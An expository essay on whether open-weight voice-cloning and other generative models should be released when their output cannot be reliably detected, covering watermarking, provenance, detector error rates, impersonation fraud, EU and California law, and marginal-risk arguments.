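# Should open generative models be released when their output cannot be reliably detected?

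## What open release, detection and impersonation fraud mean

A generator is a model that produces synthetic text, speech, images or video. Some developers keep their generators on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, which are the trained parameters that make the model work. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it on a private machine and modify it. These releases benefit researchers, small firms and speakers of languages that large companies neglect. They can also benefit fraudsters, because a model that narrates an audiobook in its author's voice can also produce a plea for money in that voice.

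Voice cloning, the synthesis of a particular person's voice from a sample of it, is a clear example of the problem. Suppose a developer has finished a speech model that needs only a few seconds of recording, and current detectors, tools that estimate whether an item came from a generator, miss most of its output. Should the detectors' failure affect whether the developer publishes the model's weights?

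Open voice-cloning models already circulate. In January 2026 Alibaba's Qwen Team released a family of speech models that clone a voice from three seconds of audio, described in *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026). Their Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and modification. Ten months later, *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) described a smaller model from the San Francisco company Zyphra that generates cloned speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone. On Zyphra's own benchmark, the model's clones of voices recorded in everyday conditions scored 77.5 out of 100 for similarity to the speaker, compared with 76.4 for the better of the two commercial cloning services with a reported score. Zyphra published the weights and the training code, and the main text of the report mentions neither a watermark nor a detector. Developers know that such models can be misused.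 The ethics statement in *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), on another voice-cloning model, lists impersonation and attempts to fool voice-based identity checks among the things the model may enable.

### From hosted service to download

Release is a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts five years of publicly announced systems into six levels of access, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale with seven. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next level, people can use it through an application, as with the image generator Midjourney. After that, other companies' software can call the model over the internet through a programming interface, and then customers can also adapt it while it stays on the provider's servers. At the next level, people can download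 the weights, as with Meta's Llama 4. At the open end, the developer also releases the training data and code, first with restrictions on use and finally without any. Many people call every downloadable model "open source", though most such releases leave out the training data and much of the code. The distinction hardly matters for fraud, because the weights and some code to run them are enough to produce speech.

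A developer has more ways to prevent fraud if it hosts a model than if it releases the weights. Every request to a hosted voice cloner passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can ask for evidence that the speaker consented, keep a record of each clip, cap the number of clips per customer and close the accounts of abusers. The developer can do none of this once people run the model on their own computers. It can vet people before they download the weights, but Solaiman considers such gating unreliable as a technical barrier because nobody can fully monitor whether an approved user passes the files on. A hosted model's weights can also leak, as happened with Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion 12 days after its hosted launch.

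Publication also runs in one direction. A company can open a closed model next year, but it cannot close an open one, an asymmetry that Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat as a defining feature of the risk. The point carries some weight coming from them, since one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, develops models itself and the document argues at length for the benefits of openness. Three powers disappear together:

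- Recall. Hosting sites can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual abusers, but a motivated person can find a copy that someone stored or posted elsewhere.
- Logging. The developer no longer learns who uses the model or for what, and so cannot spot a pattern of abuse or trace a fraudulent clip to an account.
- Forced updates. A hosted provider can repair a fault for all its users at once. The developer of an open model can publish a repaired version and hope that people install it.

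Open release affects detection because the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded. If the developer creates a better watermark six months after release, those copies will still produce speech without it.

Microsoft's speech model VibeVoice remained in use after the company withdrew part of it. According to the project page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company opened the model on 25 August 2025 and took down the text-to-speech code on 5 September, after finding uses "inconsistent with the stated intent". AEmotion Studio has since published a mirror, also called *VibeVoice*, with the missing code restored from a community copy, which the original licence permits. In November 2026, fourteen months after the removal, Clark and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter VibeVoice as an ordinary comparison model in their benchmark. The case is an imperfect test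 of recall, because Microsoft removed code and its page still linked to the weights of a smaller version in 2026. But even a more thorough withdrawal would have had difficulty removing copies that other people already held.

### Three ways to recognise synthetic content

Passive detection relies only on traces in the content itself. An engineer trains a classifier on authentic and synthetic recordings until it can separate them by regularities, perhaps in the fine structure of the sound, and then runs it on recordings of unknown origin. This doesn't require the generator's developer to help or even know about it, but the detector's maker has to keep up with new generators, and somebody has to install the tool where the fakes arrive. The traces are also flaws, which developers work to remove for reasons unrelated to fraud. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI models should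 include detection mechanisms*, expected passive detection to decline quickly for this reason, and Bengio and colleagues say today's detectors have only "a limited success rate".

A watermark is a hidden signal that the generator, or software attached to it, places in the content so that a matching tool can recognise it. In audio, it is a pattern in the sound wave too faint for a listener to notice. Some methods work by altering the random choices a model makes as it generates content, which Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, compares to loading dice. A secret key tilts these choices, and the detector, which has the key, calculates how likely the resulting pattern would be if they had not been tilted. The smaller that probability, the stronger the evidence that the item came from this particular model. A developer can build a detector only for its own watermark, so a bank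 checking a recording would need the detectors of every generator in common use, or a service that combined them.

Watermarking depends on the developer to add the mark and supply the matching detector. A hosted provider can mark each clip before it leaves the server. With an open-weight model, watermarking also depends on the user, because someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the marking step. Tse and colleagues conclude that such labels are unenforceable on local copies, even when the developer builds them into the weights. How far that conclusion holds is a separate technical dispute.

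Provenance data is information about a file's origin and edits. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group that Microsoft co-founded. In the process that Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, the camera, editing program or generator records how it made or changed the file, then signs the record cryptographically. If anyone alters the record, the signature no longer matches, and the recipient's software can report the mismatch. A newsroom can sign an authentic interview the same way a generator can sign a synthetic one. The method works only if the tool writes the record, each platform preserves it, and the recipient's software checks and displays it. A valid signature identifies the signer and shows that the file is unchanged, but Young and colleagues stress that it does not prove the content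 true. A missing record shows even less, since many authentic recordings have none.

Knott and colleagues describe another method, in which the provider stores everything its model generates and compares suspect items with that archive. This suits a hosted service but doesn't work for a model that other people run on their own machines, because their output never reaches the archive.

Passive detection is therefore the only one of these methods that doesn't require the cooperation of the person running the generator. A fraudster is very unlikely to cooperate, so failures of passive detection matter much more for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

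### What the error rates mean

A detector's true-positive rate is the share of synthetic items that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of authentic items that it flags. Most detectors give each item a score, and the operator chooses how high the score must be for the item to be flagged. Raising that threshold flags fewer authentic items but misses more synthetic ones.

The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common fakes are among the recordings it checks. Suppose a bank takes 100,000 calls in a day, 100 of them from callers using a cloned voice, and its detector has a true-positive rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It flags 90 of the clones and misses 10, but it also flags 999 of the 99,900 genuine callers. The staff have to deal with 1,089 alarms, of which about one in twelve is correct. If a forensic examiner used the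 same detector on 1,000 recordings, half of them fake, it would flag 450 fakes and 5 authentic recordings, and about 99 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

Srinivasan judged that even a 1 per cent false-positive rate would be too high for many practical uses, including spam filtering and education, and the bank's arithmetic suggests why. Error rates also depend on the test conditions. A detector that does well on clean studio files from familiar generators may do much worse on a compressed phone call from a new one. Detectability, meaning how reliably a generator's output can be told from authentic content, therefore depends on the conditions too, and a law that required a "reliable" detector would have to state them. Knott and colleagues would leave the acceptable error levels to the interpretation of the law, because both the technology and the attacks on it change.

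### Impersonation fraud and where a detector could sit

Impersonation fraud means obtaining money or access by posing as a person or organization the victim trusts. It is much older than voice cloning and usually takes one of a few forms. A parent or grandparent gets a call from a supposed relative who has had an accident or been arrested and needs money at once. An employee in a finance department hears from someone posing as the chief executive, who wants an urgent and confidential payment. In a more elaborate version, the employee joins a video call on which all the familiar colleagues are synthetic. In each case the fraudster relies on the victim's trust in a particular person and on a reason not to stop and check. A cloned voice strengthens that trust, since people tend to treat a known voice as identification.

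Impersonation fraud can also target machines. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the American standards agency NIST, notes that synthetic voices and images may fool biometric systems, which identify people by their physical traits, as well as mislead people into approving fraudulent transactions. It is harder to determine how much cloned voices contribute to actual losses.

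NIST divides the life of synthetic content into creation, publication and consumption. A faked video of a politician passes through all three stages, and the platform that publishes it has time to examine the file. A fraudulent phone call goes almost directly from creation to consumption. It carries sound but no file to which signed provenance data could be attached. A detector has to work within seconds, using only the audio received over the line.

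There are four obvious places to put a detector. On the victim's phone, it could give a warning during the call, when a warning is most useful, but it would have to analyse private conversations and run on a small device. NIST thought in 2024 that most of the techniques it surveyed might be years away from wide use on mobile devices. A bank can test callers' voices and hold suspicious payments, but it cannot hear the earlier call in which someone posing as a grandson persuaded the customer to pay. A social media or messaging platform can check uploaded clips for watermarks and signed records at large scale, but it plays no part in an ordinary phone call. Meeting software can compare the picture, the sound and the account each participant used to join. A false alarm there interrupts a real meeting and may accuse a real chief executive of being an impostor, so a firm would soon switch off a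 detector that often made that mistake.

### Three views of release

Knott and colleagues make the strictest proposal. They argue that the law should require any organisation that builds a generator for public use to demonstrate a reliable detector for its output before release, and to offer the public that detector free. A second view is that developers should remain free to publish unless someone shows that the release adds harm beyond what existing tools already allow. This added harm is called marginal risk. A third view is that developers should widen access in steps, or publish some components and withhold others, and decide at each step whether to continue.

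This disagreement is partly about values, such as how much weight open research deserves against the losses of fraud victims, but much of it is about facts. The strict view requires a detector that keeps working after strangers have modified the model. If no such detector can exist, this condition amounts to a ban on open release, and its supporters would have to defend it as one. The case for publishing by default depends on what a fraudster would do without the new model. If a hosted service or a model downloaded last year would work just as well, withholding the weights protects nobody. Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases can add up to a large risk even if each adds an acceptable amount. Staged release makes sense only if developers learn something at the early steps that could change the later ones, and if the weights do not leak in the meantime. All three views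 also depend on whether spotting the fake is what stops the payment, or whether a call back to a known number would work better.

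## The case for requiring a working detector before release

The strict view of release took its clearest form in a 2023 proposal mainly about text. That July, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) published *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms*, a report for a project of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body. They argued that before a company releases a new state-of-the-art foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks, it should have to demonstrate a reliable detector for the model's output. In October, twelve of the group, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, published a broader version in a journal, applying the condition to any foundation model intended for public use. Anyone would be able to use the detector to check whether the model had produced all or part of an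 item.

Proponents of a detector requirement argue that people need to judge machine-made content differently from human work, even if it is no worse. A teacher who reads an essay wants to know how much the student has learned, and a client who pays for a report wants to know how carefully the contractor checked it. Proponents compare this need to the need for ingredients lists on food. Shoppers have no general right to know what is in everything they eat, but for some products the need is strong enough to make the producer tell them. Laws that require people to label the synthetic content they share don't meet this need, because anyone who wants to deceive will leave the label off, so recipients need their own way to detect it.

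The July report treats fraud as a side issue, mentioning it briefly as a reason for police to want detectors, and the design reflects that. The user uploads an item and receives an analysis, which suits a teacher with an essay, but a grandmother on the phone to a supposed grandson has nothing to upload. A bank could connect the same detector to its telephone lines, but the proposal doesn't require that. *AI content detection in the emerging information ecosystem* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) later recommended requiring news, social media and search companies to use reliable detectors, but didn't recommend this for banks or telephone networks.

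### Why the builder should supply the detector

Supporters of this requirement expect passive detection to become less effective. A reliable detector will then depend on a change to the generator itself, such as a watermark or a log of its output. The organisation that builds the generator is the one that can make this change, so supporters conclude that it should be responsible for making detection work.

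The decline of passive detection is a forecast, and it doesn't hold for every generator at all times. In 2024, Knott and colleagues themselves called some independent detectors of Stable Diffusion images "impressively reliable". But they explained that such success may not last, because once researchers identify a difference between synthetic and authentic content, the developer of the next generator can eliminate it.

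The claim about who can change the generator is weaker for open-weight models, because after release every user can change them too.

A law that binds every company would also remove an economic disadvantage, because a company that makes its output easy to detect may lose customers to one that doesn't. Knott and colleagues recount a 2024 report in The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had held an internal detector for two years without releasing it. The newspaper's sources put it at 99.9 per cent effective on ChatGPT texts of sufficient length. In a survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30 per cent said they would use it less if it supported reliable detection and a rival did not. If this is right, a good detector existed and competition discouraged its release. The case is weaker evidence about open models, because OpenAI ran ChatGPT on its own machines and could mark or log every reply.

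The nearest precedent in the July report is OpenAI's 2019 release of the text generator GPT-2. OpenAI published the model in stages while it and its partners studied whether people and classifiers could recognise the output. Classifiers were sometimes only 74 per cent accurate on text from versions of the full model that researchers had adapted to a particular subject. For texts of around 200 words the figure was about 95 per cent, which would still be too low for a bank that screened every call. Knott and colleagues think this work implicitly supported the decision to publish the full model, though OpenAI never called a detector a precondition and doubted that automatic detection would remain feasible.

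### One tool for many detectors

Since each detector would cover only its own developer's output, Knott and colleagues propose an aggregator, a public tool that sends an item to the detectors of all the generators in common use and combines their results. A company, a charity, a regulator or the developers themselves could run it. It might give the probability that a model wrote each passage of a long text, and give no result for a very short one. Firms that build products on another developer's model would not need to provide their own detector, because the original model's detector would still work on their output.

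According to the paper, the aggregator would only need to cover the most popular generators, since a few products tend to dominate the market. That is reasonable for student essays, but a fraudster can choose a less popular generator precisely because the aggregator doesn't cover it.

Combining detectors also increases false alarms. Suppose an aggregator flags a recording whenever any of its twenty detectors does, each detector has a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. The aggregator would wrongly flag about 18 per cent of authentic recordings (1 − 0.99²⁰). If each detector wrongly flagged only one authentic recording in a million, the aggregator would wrongly flag about one in 50,000. An aggregator is therefore practical only if its detectors have very low error rates, and a detector that looks for a secret watermark is more likely to achieve them than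 one that looks for faint flaws in the sound.

### What would count as reliable

Knott and colleagues would test a detector on human-made and synthetic items that were not in its training data. The law would not name a method, but it would require a detector that is reliable "in the current adversarial context". A developer would therefore have to show that the detector works against the evasion techniques in use at the time, not only on clean output, and the standard would rise for each new model as those techniques improve. Knott and colleagues expect this contest between detection and evasion to continue indefinitely, and they concede that the rule will not produce perfect detection.

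With open weights, the result of such a test depends on which copy of the model the regulator examines. Suppose a developer publishes a voice cloner with a watermark, and the matching detector finds 99 per cent of clips from the published version. Suppose also that nine in ten fraudulent clips come from copies without the watermark, and the detector finds none of these. Of 1,000 fraudulent clips, 100 carry the watermark and the detector finds 99, so it catches just under 10 per cent of the fraudulent clips, compared with 99 per cent in the regulator's test.

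A regulator could instead include modified copies in the test. This fits the phrase "current adversarial context" better, since an adversary would obviously try to remove the watermark. The condition then becomes very hard for an open model to meet, though how hard depends on whether a watermark can survive in weights that other people control.

The authors admit that enforcement "is likely to be harder for open-source providers", and they offer some partial remedies. Most open models are modifications of a few well-known ones, so a mark in the originals could carry over to the modified versions if the licences required people to keep it. Developers might make the marking code hard to remove. Any open model with many users would also come to the attention of the authorities. For small groups and state-sponsored actors who ignore the rule, the authors rely on ordinary police work. These measures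 would work best on honest developers, because a criminal who is already committing fraud has little reason to respect a licence.

### If no reliable detector can be shown

Taken literally, the proposal would bar developers from releasing a model until they could demonstrate a detector for it. Knott and colleagues don't state this consequence. They argue that the requirement is technically feasible and write as though developers will be able to meet it. Their discussion of licences and hard-to-remove code also shows that in 2023 they expected some open models to comply.

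They also leave lawmakers to decide whether the rule should cover models that people already use, and whether it should cover public repositories such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers post code and weights. A rule that exempted repositories would exempt most open-weight models. The July report also raises the question of whether universities and small companies should have to comply. Neither version covers what happens if a detector works on the day of release but fails a year later, when nobody can recall the copies of an open model.

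By 2024 Knott and colleagues had taken a firmer position, recommending regulation to prevent developers from publishing the weights of new "frontier" models, the most capable ones from the best-resourced companies. They gave two reasons related to detection: people can remove the code that supports detection from an open model, and they can use an open model to practise evading other detectors.

This answer doesn't fit voice cloning well. A voice cloner doesn't need to be a frontier model in that sense to be useful to a fraudster. Zyphra, whose voice cloner runs on a phone, is a much smaller company than the ones the authors had in mind, and a ban on open frontier models might not cover its model. Requiring a detector for every voice cloner would cover it, but lawmakers would then have to decide whether they were willing to stop releases of this kind altogether.

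### The European Union: marks as far as feasible

Legislators in Europe and California have adopted parts of the idea without that consequence. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to ensure that their output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The requirement covers audio, images, video and text, with exceptions for standard editing and some law enforcement uses. The technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", and providers may consider the cost, the type of content and the state of the art.

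Knott and colleagues welcome the feasibility clause in Article 50(2) because it allows for periods when the people who evade detection are ahead. But their 2023 proposal would make a developer wait until detection works, whereas the clause lets a developer that has done what is feasible release its system even if detection works badly.

The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's guidance page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

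Article 2(12) of the Act exempts systems under free and open-source licences from most of its rules, but not from this duty, which falls under Article 50. It is less clear whether published weights count as a system. Article 50(2) binds providers of AI systems, and the Act's recitals describe a model as a component that becomes a system only when somebody adds other parts, such as a user interface. A developer that publishes a voice cloner with an application to run it seems to be the provider of a system, but one that publishes only the weights may be able to argue that the duty falls on whoever builds the application. The European Commission left the question of which providers and systems the article covers to separate guidelines.

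The code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on 10 June 2026, is voluntary and adds no duties to those in the Act. It matters in practice because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it an adequate way to comply. A provider that doesn't sign still has to obey Article 50(2).

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's account of the final text, no single marking technique yet meets all four legal requirements, so in practice signatories need at least two layers. For a voice clip, that would usually mean a signed and time-stamped record attached to the file and a watermark in the sound. One layer is enough for a closed physical product and for free-form text, which cannot carry an attached record. Text under 200 tokens (the word fragments that models process) needs no watermark.

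Signatories must also offer a detector for their output, in principle free of charge. A provider with fewer than one million monthly users may charge a heavy user a reasonable fee if the detector is expensive to run. Regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups always get free, unlimited access. Freshfields does not list banks or telephone companies among these groups, so a bank that wanted to screen every call might have to pay.

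The closest thing to the proposed aggregator is a deadline. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, so that a user need not try each company's tool in turn. They can do this in several ways:

- a standard connection that sends each query to the right detector
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that names the detector to use
- a shared detector that a group of signatories runs
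- any other arrangement that works comparably well.

Freshfields reports that the final text of the code softened the marking requirements first planned for developers of models, as opposed to finished systems. According to GitHub, the software-hosting company, an open-source developer satisfies the code if its documentation tells later users about good practice. If so, a developer can follow the code and publish an unmarked voice cloner with a page of advice, without first demonstrating a detector.

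### California: from detection to verification

The *California AI Transparency Act*, passed in 2024 as Senate Bill 942, was closer in wording to the original proposal. The law, which did not cover text, required developers of generators with more than one million monthly users to offer a free "AI detection tool" that anyone could use to check whether the developer's system had created or altered an image, video or audio recording. Developers also had to embed a hidden disclosure in the output and offer users a visible one.

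Lawmakers later postponed the law's start from January to August 2026, and by then they were already rewriting it. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the amending bill, explained why in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1000* (2026). He wrote that the leading ways of recording a file's origin no longer matched the law's description, and that some marking methods could not yet withstand attack. The law also required platforms to read marks only if the marks followed common standards, but it did not require developers to follow those standards.

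California's governor signed Senate Bill 1000 on 30 September 2026, and it took effect immediately. The final version (CalMatters, 2026) removes the threshold of one million users, so the law now covers anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in California, including a student who posts an image generator online. Developers no longer have to offer a visible label, but they must still embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, to the extent technically feasible. The disclosure must include the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time, a unique identifier and whether the system created or altered the content. Systems that mainly serve as assistive technology, such as a synthetic voice for somebody who cannot speak, are exempt until 2029.

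The "AI detection tool" is now called a "disclosure verification tool". A small developer can meet this requirement by directing users to a compatible tool from another company. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supported the bill, told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the change meant "shifting the obligation from passive detection to active and embedded disclosure". The practical change is smaller than the new name suggests, because the 2024 law already required the developer's tool to be able to read the hidden disclosure and set no minimum accuracy for content without a disclosure.

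Under both the European and Californian laws, a developer complies by marking its output and supplying a tool that finds the mark. Neither law requires the developer to show that the output can be recognised once the mark is gone. For Alibaba's or Zyphra's voice cloner, the legal question is whether the software marks its clips. Evidence that detectors miss every unmarked clip would not by itself stop the release. The Knott proposal is stricter, at least if regulators test the detector on output from which people have removed the marks.

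A mark-based rule can also mislead people about content that lacks a mark. Becker gave this as a reason for dropping visible labels, since they may suggest that unlabelled content is authentic. WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people record and preserve video evidence, raised a related concern in a letter to the senator, saying that if only some synthetic content is clearly marked, the public learns that marks are no guide at all. A bank would make the mistake Becker described if it treated a missing watermark as evidence that a caller was genuine.

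### What hosting sites must do from January 2027

California also answered the question about repositories that Knott and colleagues had left open. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) says that a site offering a generative system's source code or weights for download "shall not knowingly make available" a system that does not place the required disclosures. The rule takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets no minimum size for sites, so it applies to a university's download page as well as to Hugging Face and GitHub.

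Senate Bill 1000 leaves this hosting rule unchanged but expands the disclosure duty it refers to. When the rule passed, that duty applied only to generators with more than a million monthly users. The bill removes that threshold, so the duty now covers every publicly accessible image, video and audio generator, and hosts apparently have to take all of them into account. The final text in CalMatters contains no new exemption for hosts.

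Much depends on the word "knowingly", which the law does not define. A host probably does not have to test every upload, but it could hardly deny knowledge if a model's description stated that it adds no watermark, or if someone sent in a complaint with evidence. A cautious host might ask each developer to declare that its model marks its output. The penalty is $5,000 per violation. For developers, large platforms and makers of recording devices, each day counts as a new violation. That provision does not mention hosts, so a court would have to decide whether to count a host's violations by model, by download or in some other way.

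It is also unclear what the developer of an open model must do to comply. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", a demanding standard for software that users run on their own computers. If courts enforced this standard fully and no mark could meet it, a host could not knowingly offer any open voice cloner to Californians. But the final text qualifies the whole duty with "to the extent it is technically feasible", which suggests that a developer would comply by including the best mark available, even if a skilled user could remove it. This milder reading is more plausible because the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as limiting the disclosure requirements to what is feasible and acknowledged that common software can strip watermarks.

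Even on that reading, the hosting rule could have some effect. A person who removes the watermark from a voice cloner and posts the new version publicly has arguably produced a generative system too, and a host that learns of it must take it down. People who already have a copy would keep it, but others would have to look beyond the best-known sites, which may deter casual abusers more than organised ones.

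Industry groups opposed the 2025 bill as premature. The Consumer Technology Association, quoted in the Senate Rules Committee's *AB 853* (2025), objected that "it attempts to legislate before the tools for compliance are widely available". Knott and colleagues would probably answer that companies build such tools when the law gives them a reason to. That argument is more persuasive for watermarks in hosted services, which companies know how to add, than for permanent marks in open weights.

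### The dispute over open-source licences

The most disputed question about Senate Bill 1000 was what a developer must do when someone else removes the mark. The 2024 law already required developers to make licensees keep the disclosure by contract, and to revoke the licence of any licensee they knew had removed it. The June 2026 draft kept this approach and would have given a developer 72 hours to terminate the licence after learning of a violation by an identifiable licensee.

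GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs opposed this provision as a coalition. They argued that open-source licences are designed to be perpetual and irrevocable so that programmers can build on other people's work without fear of losing the right to use it. They said a duty to revoke would conflict with widely used licences and create uncertainty for every project that depended on the code. They also considered the duty unnecessary because the law already applies directly to anyone who modifies a generator and offers it to the public. They asked California to accept notice in a model's documentation, as they said the European code does. Two of the four members host other people's models and would benefit from lighter rules, but the coalition's description of the licences is accurate for many releases. Alibaba's speech models, for example, carry the Apache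 2.0 licence, which grants an irrevocable right to use and modify them.

Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, rejected the objection on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software. Kühn argued that the widely used generators are proprietary services, and that GitHub had not named any open model that the law would obstruct. Permissive licences such as MIT let a distributor add terms. The GPL, a licence that requires people to share their changes on the same terms, ends automatically when somebody violates it. The argument about proprietary services does not apply to downloadable voice cloners, some of which are released under permissive licences. The point about extra terms is better, since a developer can add a marking requirement to its next release. However, that release would no longer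 have a plain Apache or MIT licence, and the new terms would not bind people who already hold an earlier version.

In a letter of 17 August 2026, WITNESS urged lawmakers to preserve the license termination provision as drafted. It reasoned that once a licensee has modified a generator to drop its disclosures, the original developer's compliance protects nobody, and that termination was the only way to stop that licensee.

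They changed it instead. The final law requires a developer to tell licensees about their legal obligations when it grants the licence. If the developer later learns that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, it has 72 hours to terminate the licence or notify the licensee. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, a notified licensee has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using and distributing it, and to report which it has done. If the licensee doesn't report, or reports that it has done neither, the developer must inform the state's Attorney General.

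This meets the coalition's main objection, because a developer can keep an irrevocable licence and send a notice, and the statute itself then requires the licensee to stop. The coalition did not get everything it wanted, since a notice in the documentation is not enough once the developer knows of a violation.

The procedure works best against a company that builds a public product on an open model, because the developer can identify and contact the company. The law does not require developers to monitor or investigate what licensees do. Someone who downloads a voice cloner anonymously, removes the watermark and uses the altered model for phone calls is unlikely ever to receive a notice.

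## The case for open release unless added harm is shown

Rules that require AI output to be marked do little to stop a fraudster who runs an altered voice cloner at home, but they affect people who use open models lawfully. Supporters of open release conclude that lawmakers should restrict a model only after someone has shown that publishing it adds harm.

### How to measure added harm

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this argument into a method. Most of the 25 co-authors worked at universities and non-profit groups, though a few came from companies that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub. Their method borrows from threat modelling in computer security, and an assessor applies it to one kind of misuse at a time, in six steps:

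1. Identify the threat. The assessor names the misuse, the people likely to attempt it, their resources and how they would go about it. A lone hacker and a state agency need separate analyses.
2. Describe the existing risk. How much of this harm already happens without open models?
3. Describe the existing defences. These may be technical, like the filters that catch fraudulent email, or legal, like criminal penalties.
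4. Look for evidence of added risk. The assessor compares the open model with web search, older software and closed models. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds nothing, while one that produces more illegal material than the police can handle adds a lot, even if the crime is old. The comparison has to take closed services as they really are, since people get round their safeguards too.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against whatever is new. Defenders adapt, sometimes with the help of the same models.
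6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or what they will cost to run.

Kapoor and colleagues used the six steps to rate seven earlier studies, each on a different misuse. They found that only one, a 2023 study of computer-generated child abuse imagery, covered every step. Of the other six, four offered no evidence of added risk, which is the fourth step, and two offered some.

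For voice-cloning scams, they chose a 2019 paper by Aviv Ovadya and Jess Whittlestone. It identified the threat clearly and stated its assumptions, but they gave it only partial marks on the other four steps. It described two synthetic-media companies' safeguards without examining how well these worked, and it hardly compared open models with closed ones or with other tools a fraudster might use.

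Kapoor and colleagues found that nobody had yet shown how much risk open voice cloning adds. They did not attempt the analysis themselves, and they did not find that the added risk is small. Their finding is about one paper, written before the current generation of voice cloners.

They did attempt it for two other misuses, with opposite results. For the automated discovery of software flaws, they judged the added risk of open models low, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. For sexual images of real people made without consent, they judged the added risk considerable, because open image models can be adapted to depict a particular person, non-experts can use the adapted versions, and the developer's safeguards are easy to bypass. So the method does not always favour release. The second case resembles voice cloning, which also copies a particular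 person.

The method's designers acknowledge that it does not weigh the added risk against the benefits of release, so it cannot settle a release decision by itself. They also acknowledge that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### What people gain from open weights

Privacy is the most direct benefit. A clinic that runs a speech model on its own computers does not have to send patients' recordings to another company. Tse and colleagues add that local models work where the internet connection is unreliable. Somebody who depends on a synthetic voice can still speak when the network fails or a provider closes its service, if the model runs locally.

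*VoiceCraft* (2024), a paper on an open voice cloner from the University of Texas at Austin and the company Rembrand, also lists assistive speech as the first benefit. People who have lost their voice could communicate more easily, and podcasters could correct a mistake without re-recording the passage. The developers expected synthetic speech in many accents to help train better speech recognition.

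Speakers of small languages benefit from open models because outsiders can adapt them without the developer's permission. A company may see no profit in a language with few speakers, but a university or volunteer group can train an existing model further on recordings of it. Bengio and colleagues point out that communities with few resources could not afford to build such systems from scratch.

The economic case is less certain. Open models let small firms build products without renting a model from a rival, which should increase competition. But Kapoor and colleagues concede that the size of these benefits is "largely undocumented" and that open models are unlikely to make the market for chips and computing power less concentrated.

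Most of these benefits would remain if open voice cloners had to add an inaudible watermark, so they count more against a ban than against a watermarking rule. Assistive speech is a partial exception, because a bank that rejected every caller with a synthetic voice would also reject customers who have no other voice.

### Does publication help detection?

Detectors need examples of what they are supposed to detect. A researcher who has a model's weights can generate as many clips as necessary, modify the model as a fraudster might, and test whether a detector still works. Other laboratories can repeat the experiment on the same version years later, which is difficult with hosted models because companies retire them. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) also lists security research among the benefits of open image and video models.

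VoiceCraft's developers knew their speech model could help fraudsters, but they wrote that releasing it openly would "catalyze the development of more robust countermeasures" and let many people look for weaknesses at once. They published the weights while they were still working on their own watermarks and detectors, and their paper listed how to watermark and detect synthetic speech as an open problem.

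Open release benefits research, but the risk comes first. A fraudster can use a new voice cloner on the day of release, before detectors have been updated to recognize its output. A developer could also give detection researchers the model before anyone else. The best reason to go further and release it publicly is that doing so reaches people the developer would not have thought to invite.

### Safety outside the model

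Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the six-step method, made a more basic objection to judging models in isolation. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they argued that whether an output is harmful usually depends on facts the model does not have. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks the recipient into opening a dangerous link. The text may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, with the danger in the linked page, so a model could not refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write ordinary ones.

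A cloned voice saying "I've lost my phone, can you send me some money?" may likewise be a line from a film, a message that a disabled user wants to speak aloud, or an attempted fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences where attackers use the output, as email providers do when they scan messages and block known malicious links. For voice fraud, those defences would cover payments and phone calls as much as recordings.

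They allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child abuse imagery. They also accept in a footnote that blanket refusals are sometimes justified despite their drawbacks, as when a developer blocks all nude images because the model cannot distinguish consensual images from non-consensual ones.

That footnote matters for voice cloning because a developer could publish a speech model with a fixed set of voices and withhold the ability to copy new ones. This would prevent some fraud without knowing the user's intentions, but it would also remove the feature that people losing their own voice need most. The essay shows that a model cannot identify fraud, which is not enough to conclude that every capability is worth publishing.

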